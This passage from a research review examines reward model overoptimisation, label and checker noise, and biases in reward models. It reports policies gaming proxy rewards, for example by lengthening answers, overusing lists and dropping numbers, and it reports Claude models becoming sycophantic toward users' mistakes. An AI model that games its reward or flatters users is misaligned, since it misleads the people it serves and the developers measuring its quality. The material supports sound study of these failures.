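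Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 and raises √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Raising it another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons. The gold reward may not rise by the same percentage, because the fitted curve also has a constant.

The fit doesn't show that the proof describes real reward models. The theory treats a comparison as informative only about the two answers in it, and represents generalisation only by the stand-in p. But the proxies in the experiment scored new answers to new prompts, so the whole gain came from generalisation. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either, at least for the four prompts that the researchers checked. The researchers used no human labels and trained no policy on the proxies, leaving both to future work.

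### Errors with heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works depends on how common very large errors are in the reward model. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet give answers no better than that policy's. This result concerns the overall distribution of errors, whereas the worst-case regret theorems discussed earlier allow for a badly placed error on a single answer.

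One such policy raises the total probability of all answers scoring above some high threshold t to 1/t. These answers then add at least about 1 to the average score, however high the threshold. If their total probability was originally P, the resulting KL divergence is about (1/t)·log(1/(tP)). The table compares a heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a light-tailed one.

| Chance of a score above t | Threshold t | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
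|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to make extreme answers more likely tends to zero as the threshold rises, but with the light tail it stays at about one nat because those answers are so improbable. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

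Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. In most tests, the scores of randomly sampled text were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the reward models' scores are light-tailed, although no search can cover every possible sequence. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

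If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for answers whose gold reward is below −1 or above 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. A score of 6 requires either a gold reward of 6, which has a chance of about one in a billion, or a mediocre answer with an error of at least 5, which is far more common, so selecting for ever higher scores yields answers whose gold reward is at most 1.

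The turning point can also be very sensitive to the spread of the scores. In an earlier example of best-of-N, wrong answers scored lower on average than correct ones but varied more. If correct and wrong answers have normal scores with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)].

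In that example, correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so this gives about 7 samples. Lowering the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises the result to about 3,000. All the scores here are light-tailed, so light tails alone don't prevent overoptimisation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) are more optimistic about light tails in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They conclude that when the gold reward and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. Their example of overoptimisation has a heavy-tailed error. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kwa and colleagues' example, where dependence is enough to stop the gold reward from growing.

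Best-of-N is less vulnerable to heavy tails than training with a KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of moderately heavy-tailed rewards, the average score under best-of-N can grow no faster than a power of log N, so a tiny divergence can't produce an enormous score. But the gold reward can still fall. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, independent heavy-tailed errors eventually made best-of-N worse, while normally distributed errors never did. For the mildest of the heavy tails, the downturn lay beyond the largest N they tried, 512.

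### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also lose quality when optimised too far, even though DPO needs no separate reward model. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty weights for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

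With all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy overoptimised almost at once. The largest overoptimised less, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

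DPO's implicit reward for an answer is the penalty weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The training loss depends only on the difference in this reward between the two answers in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting policy gives the first two equally often. The data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives these two answers equally often, whether it gives each of them half the time or gives each 1% of the time and the third answer, which no one has judged, the other 98%.

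In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. They also found that, after controlling for model size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the policy's win rate. A developer who monitors only ranking accuracy or training loss could easily miss the point at which to stop training.

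### What ensembles of reward models can fix

One common remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

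Suppose the five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all of them score a second answer 1.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, by 2 to 1.5. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, by 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts the second ahead, because the first answer's variance is 4, which lowers its score to 0, while the second stays at 1.5. In this example, the two cautious rules prevent a high score from one faulty model from deciding the outcome.

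Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule, even after flipping a quarter of the training labels, though the mean did overoptimise with the flipped labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which considerably reduced the gold reward achieved.

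Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less, a single network with three output layers that each produce their own score. Under PPO, this design reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models.

Averaging an ensemble of reward models can only remove errors that the models don't share. If half of the error variance is common to all members and half is independent, averaging five models leaves 50% plus a fifth of the other 50%, or 60% of the original variance. No number of models could bring it below 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on its mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such reward models. The gap shrinks as 1/√n,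 where n is the number of models, but adding models doesn't correct errors in that average.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models agree, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. At a given size, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ordinary training leaves each model's scores for a prompt free to shift by an arbitrary constant, which makes the lowest or median score across models meaningless, so the researchers changed the training loss to fix that constant before combining the models.

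Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons on average. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. In reinforcement learning, the judge's reward fell less often when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, but it still fell in some cases. A language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more overoptimisation than this judge did.

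The remaining failures were easy to recognise. In the helpful-assistant data, about 8% of answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models judged overall quality. When the reward models judged factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of each ensemble favoured these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise.

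## Random errors in labels and rewards

Errors that favour no particular kind of answer tend to cancel out over many labels, unlike the shared errors that remain in an ensemble. A reward model can therefore rank answers well even if a large share of its training labels are wrong, as long as the mistakes are random.

### What random flips do to preferences

Suppose that a share p of careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B, and that each label then flips with probability q, whatever the answers contain. A label favours A if the judge preferred A and the label survived, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped. So

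observed preference = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − 2q)p.

If p is 80% and q is 0.3, the observed preference is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62%, so answer A still wins most comparisons. For any q below 0.5, a true preference above 50% stays above 50%, and the two answers keep their order. At q = 0.5, each answer wins half the comparisons regardless of p, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

Flipping labels at random with probability q multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2q, so at q = 0.3 an 80% preference appears as 62%. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so for closely matched answers a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, or 6.25 times at q = 0.3. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, seven labels are enough when the observed preference is 80%, but it takes about 45 when it is 62%. A reward model doesn't need 45 labels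 for each pair, because it pools evidence from many different pairs. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, also found slow growth in gold reward when they flipped 33.6% of the labels.

Flips also shrink the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and a 62% preference to a gap of 0.49. Smaller gaps don't affect best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning the same KL penalty then keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and training can be slower. A developer who knows q can undo the shrinkage by building the formula into the loss. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to q = 0.05.

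### When hard prompts draw more errors

The derivation assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. The error rates of automatic checkers can also vary with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, cites a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

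If the flip rate varies between prompts and stays below 50%, each pair keeps its order, but the reward model learns less from hard prompts. A true preference of 80% becomes 77% on an easy prompt with a 5% flip rate and 56% on a hard one with a 40% flip rate. The corresponding score gaps are 1.21 and 0.24, so the policy gets a much weaker training signal towards good answers on the prompts where it probably needs the most help.

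Label errors do more harm when the flip rate exceeds 50% on some prompts. Suppose that 80% of pairs are easy, with 10% of labels wrong, and 20% are hard, with 60% wrong. The average error rate is only 20%, but most labels on the hard pairs favour the worse answer, and collecting more of them only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model. Inattention can't cause this, since a judge who guesses at random is wrong half the time. Such errors are systematic and arise when judges prefer the worse answer, perhaps because it is a fluent but mistaken proof.

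### How many labels are wrong

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and every disagreement came from a mistake, their flip rate would be about 16%, and training would need 2.2 times as much data as with error-free labels. Agreement is only a rough guide to error, though, because two labelers can differ in taste without either being mistaken, and they can both make the same mistake.

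Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions give strong reason to doubt it, to estimate the label noise in five public datasets. The last column of the table shows how much more data a developer would need if every flagged label were a random flip.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% | 1.1 times |
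| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | 1.2 times |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% | 1.3 times |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% | 21 times |
| SHP | People | 47.77% | 500 times |

The last two figures are probably too high to be error rates, because Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate example with its own label. That suits the first three datasets, which rate answers individually, but HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two answers people preferred. A good answer that lost to a better one is labeled "rejected", and a classifier that sees only that answer may flag the label as a mistake. The low figures don't prove the data is clean either, because a classifier that has learned a bias the judges share won't flag the resulting errors.

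Their remedy, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the scores the reward model gives to similar answers and leaves the most inconsistent labels out of training. It works best when the share it leaves out is close to the share of wrong labels. After the researchers flipped some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model with ordinary training explained 64% of the variation in the clean test labels, and one trained with SelectiveRM explained 77%. The policies gained less, with the safety score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy rising from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors are consistent.

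Some apparent noise comes from forcing close comparisons into a yes-or-no label. Judges in some datasets also grade how much better one answer is, and developers can turn these grades into target probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme with targets from 0.95 for "significantly better" down to 0.65 for "negligibly better". With those targets, the ideal score gap between the two answers is 2.94 for the clearest preferences and 0.62 for the weakest, so a mistaken label on a close comparison does less harm. They consider such numbers arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data instead.

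### Step labels from sampled continuations

To label steps for a process reward model without paying annotators, researchers usually have a language model continue the solution several times from each step and check the final answers. The label can be the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or whether any of them does.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a wrong step can get a good label if the model corrects the error later, and a correct step can get a bad label if the model makes a mistake afterwards.

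Suppose a step is labeled positive if any of eight sampled continuations succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step gets a positive label with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If a correct step leaves work so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed, it gets a negative label 43% of the time. Sampling 32 continuations lowers the chance of mislabeling the correct step to 3% but raises the chance of mislabeling the wrong step to 97%. No number of samples can separate the two steps, because their continuations succeed equally often.

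Xie and colleagues compared such labels with the human ones in PRM800K, a dataset of marked mathematical solutions. They used seven models to write the continuations. Depending on the model, the labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and larger models were not consistently better. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, so the human labels are an imperfect standard.

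To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues used another language model to look for continuations that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement to between 66.7% and 71.0%. They then trained the reward model in several rounds, replacing labels that differed sharply from the model's scores with those scores.

A 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 72.7% on four mathematics benchmarks when it gave its single most likely answer. Choosing among eight answers (best-of-8) with a reward model trained on the raw labels lowered the average to 71.5%, so using the noisy reward model was worse than using none. With a reward model trained on the corrected labels, the average rose to 74.7%, and with the full method it rose to 75.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no reward model, did about as well as the full method, at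 75.8%.

### Random errors in a checker's verdicts

Errors can also enter after the labels, when a checker gives a reward directly. Let f be the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects. If these errors depend on nothing else, then

average reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward,

where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi give this formula, which reduces to the label-flip formula when f and m both equal q.

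GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Because f raises the expected reward of every answer equally, subtracting the average removes it and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − f − m. Rad and colleagues derived that learning requires J > 0, which means the checker must accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. In their model, noise within this range mainly slows learning and doesn't change where it ends. With a fixed amount of training, though, slower learning means a worse policy. At J = 0.3, their policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

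If a developer knows f and m, subtracting f from each reward and dividing by J restores the correct average. With f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The correction makes individual rewards noisier as J shrinks. GRPO's rescaling also cancels the correction unless the developer applies it after the rescaling.

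The best-known claim that training tolerates random reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. By Gupta and Joshi's account, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. If a policy can't distinguish the questions with reversed rewards from the rest, answering correctly is still the better strategy, because correct answers are rewarded on 60% of questions. The policy learned nothing when half the questions had reversed rewards.

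Much of the rise from 4.82% probably came from the model learning to present its answers in a form the checker could read, since Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% on the same benchmark before training. Models also differ in how many reversed rewards they can tolerate. A Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4.

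The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards of whole groups of answers, at rates of up to 15%, left a policy within 2 points of the clean result, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered its score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. When every answer in a group is wrong, reversing all the rewards keeps them equal, but reversing one in a group of 16 gives a wrong answer a reward 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

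In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the highest peak reward, 0.906, came from a checker with 15% false acceptances rather than from the most accurate checker. Differences of one or two hundredths are therefore probably due to chance.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

All these results depend on a checker that is right more often than wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, seemed to show that even this much accuracy is unnecessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

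| The policy earned a reward for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the ones the model gave most often to questions it usually got wrong. If random rewards train a policy nearly as well as correct ones, it is hard to see how poor rewards could limit it.

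Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training brought out a skill the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 95%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the score to about 59% and accounted for roughly half the observed gain. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" before this training raised its score by 15 points without any rewards. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

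A coin-toss reward favours no answer, so something else must have pushed the model towards code. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, a feature of GRPO and PPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 or fall to 0.008. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits random falls in the probability of common tokens but not random rises, so the model's strong habits grow stronger. When the researchers removed clipping, separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

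Random rewards did little for most other models. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. Weak and spurious rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

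Another possible explanation for the AIME result is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This doesn't prove that memorization explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new.

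Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format greatly lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, and that much of the apparent benefit of training came from recovering the accuracy the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official and standardised results. They argue that training should at least beat what the model can achieve with a few worked examples in the prompt.

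Other papers propose different mechanisms. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that this kind of training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is and doesn't supply a useful signal.

Memory of the training problems can't fully explain this effect, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found a similar one without using any training problems. An OLMo-2 model received strings of random tokens under the instruction "Solve the math problem", and a coin toss decided its rewards. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was sharply different without the instruction. Nothing in the prompts or rewards could have taught the model math, so it must have had the ability already.

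That also limits what we can conclude about bad rewards from the coin-toss result. Random rewards can make an existing ability easier to use in a model whose strongest habits happen to be good. But they contain no information about which of two answers is better, and they may reinforce bad habits if those are the model's strongest.

### Training on answers known to be wrong

A simpler problem with the wrong-answer reward is that some of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong answers were right, including eight of the 20 that Zhu and Kang (2026) examined in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with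 these lists, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with answers that were wrong.

They then studied four kinds of noise:

- wrong answers written by the model itself, after this cleaning
- random answers, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000
- a broken checker that rewards any answer in the requested box
- real human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries

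Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on its own wrong answers left it 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on the AMC competition. It did no better than with the broken checker. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over the benchmarks. With half the answers wrong, five modified algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, including one that was designed to correct for noise and was given the true error rate.

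Random answers were worse still and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. A random integer rarely matches any answer the model gives, and when it does, that answer is nearly always wrong, so the model is rewarded for an error.

To test the effect of human errors, the researchers checked 600 examples from BIRD and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic of the four tests and the only one that used several models.

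Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid. They attribute Shao and colleagues' result to correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones, and say that Lv and colleagues' random reversals don't resemble a real checker, which makes the same mistake every time. The second point is stronger. Random reversals reward all wrong answers to a question alike, so the policy has no particular wrong answer to learn, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake repeatedly. When the model already makes that mistake more often than any other, the policy also finds it easily, and its average reward was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones. The flip formula doesn't apply to these questions, because the checker is wrong about the correct answer every time.

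The first point explains less, because hidden correct answers can't account for the gains from coin tosses, which used no reference answers. Cleaning the data also didn't remove the effect entirely. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5 points between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones, and Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9. The policy trained only on wrong answers still did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, though it fell up to 6.1 points behind when each had several attempts. "Destructive" therefore fits the comparison with clean data better than the comparison with no training.

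### What carries over to learned reward models

Lv and colleagues present their work as relevant to training with reward models, whose scores are never perfectly reliable. One lesson that carries over directly is that a policy's improvement doesn't prove its reward model is good, because some policies improve even with random rewards. Developers can check for this by training a second copy of the policy with random rewards, and by repeating the test on more than one family of models and on questions newer than the models.

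The tolerance to noise carries over less well to learned reward models. Most of these experiments reversed verdicts at random, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. When it learns from labels with random flips, some of the noise averages out. The rest becomes fixed errors, as in Wen and colleagues' reward models, and a policy can find and exploit them. A policy that copes with 40% reversed rewards may therefore not cope with a reward model that misjudges 40% of pairs. Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers are a closer parallel, because they too reward the same mistake every time.

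A checker's mistakes are also limited in size, because it can give a bad answer a reward of at most 1, whereas most reward models have no upper limit on their scores. The evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Zhu and Kang leave open whether their results hold for open-ended tasks or for process reward models.

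El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, came closer by measuring the error rates of real reward models and correcting for them. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.59. Correcting for such errors raised policies' mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. But the researchers created the wrong answers for their measurements by corrupting correct ones, and a policy in training may write wrong answers that are much harder to spot.

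## Systematic errors in human judgements

More labels average out judges' random mistakes, but they don't remove a consistent preference for some feature of an answer, such as its length. As the dataset grows, the reward model learns that preference more exactly.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Suppose that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model but add a bonus b for each unit of an answer's length ℓ. With r* for the gold reward, the chance that they prefer answer A to answer B is

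P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = [r*(A) + bℓ(A)] − [r*(B) + bℓ(B)].

If judges choose A with probability P and the reward model predicts q, the average loss is −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = P. Each probability corresponds to exactly one score gap, so the best-fitting reward model has a gap of D. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its scores converge to

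r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + bℓ(y) + a constant for each prompt.

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula. A length bonus can also reverse the order of two answers. In this example, b is 0.4 per 100 words:

| Answer | Gold reward | Length bonus | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (100 words) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Long (300 words) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Without the length bonus, 62% of judges would choose the short answer, but with it 57% choose the long one. A majority of 51 judges then picks the long answer about 86% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does, so collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more certain. The long answer ranks first whenever the bonus, b, is above 0.25 per 100 words.

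Training then makes the policy's answers longer. Suppose the ideal answer has 200 words, and an answer that misses this length by z hundred words loses 0.1z² in gold reward. With a bonus of 0.4 for each hundred extra words, the proxy reward of a longer answer changes by 0.4z − 0.1z², which is highest at z = 2. The policy therefore learns to write 400 words and loses 0.4 in gold reward. Doubling the bonus leads to 600 words and a loss of 1.6. A KL penalty limits this growth but doesn't remove the incentive.

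The labels alone can't show whether such a bonus is a mistake, because users may really value the extra detail. Researchers need a separate standard, such as known correct answers or pairs that differ only in the feature.

### Length and formatting

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority votes with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

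Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too, but it was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance.

The researchers then looked for the same leanings in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a feature's presence and people's choices on the rewritten pairs was −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their data.

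Even a reward model that learned the pattern perfectly would exaggerate it somewhat. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. People choose the jargon-laden version a little more than half the time, but a reward model with that gap always ranks it first when the answers are otherwise equal. Best-of-N sampling likewise turns a slight preference into a near-certain choice.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh correctness. GPT-4o wrote most of the good and bad answers to its 1,327 prompts, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and lists. Comparing every good version with every bad version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" ones, the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

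One question was about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

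A leading reward model of the time, from the Skywork series, averaged 70.1% on the whole benchmark but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Liu and colleagues stress that this is below the 50% expected from guessing. But a judge that looked only at style would score 0% on these comparisons, so the reward model was evidently using both content and style, and style decided the result slightly more often.

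Other experiments suggest that policies exploit these preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy trained with a reward model of Stack Exchange votes learned to write longer and worse answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies also drifted towards longer summaries and more lists. Researchers have therefore observed a bias towards length or lists in labels, reward models and policies, but mostly in different datasets, so the size of the effect from labels to policies is unknown.

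### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced it from labels to a reward model to a policy, using Anthropic's data and Claude models.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then fitted a simple model to predict people's choices from these descriptions. The fitted model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but judges also favoured truthful answers.

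They next tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same labels, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the reward model's bias towards agreement. The unexplained corrections were short, and each agreeing reply was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so length and polish may explain much of the difference.

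The effect on policies was mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give sycophantic feedback on their arguments. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so preference labels can't have been the only cause.

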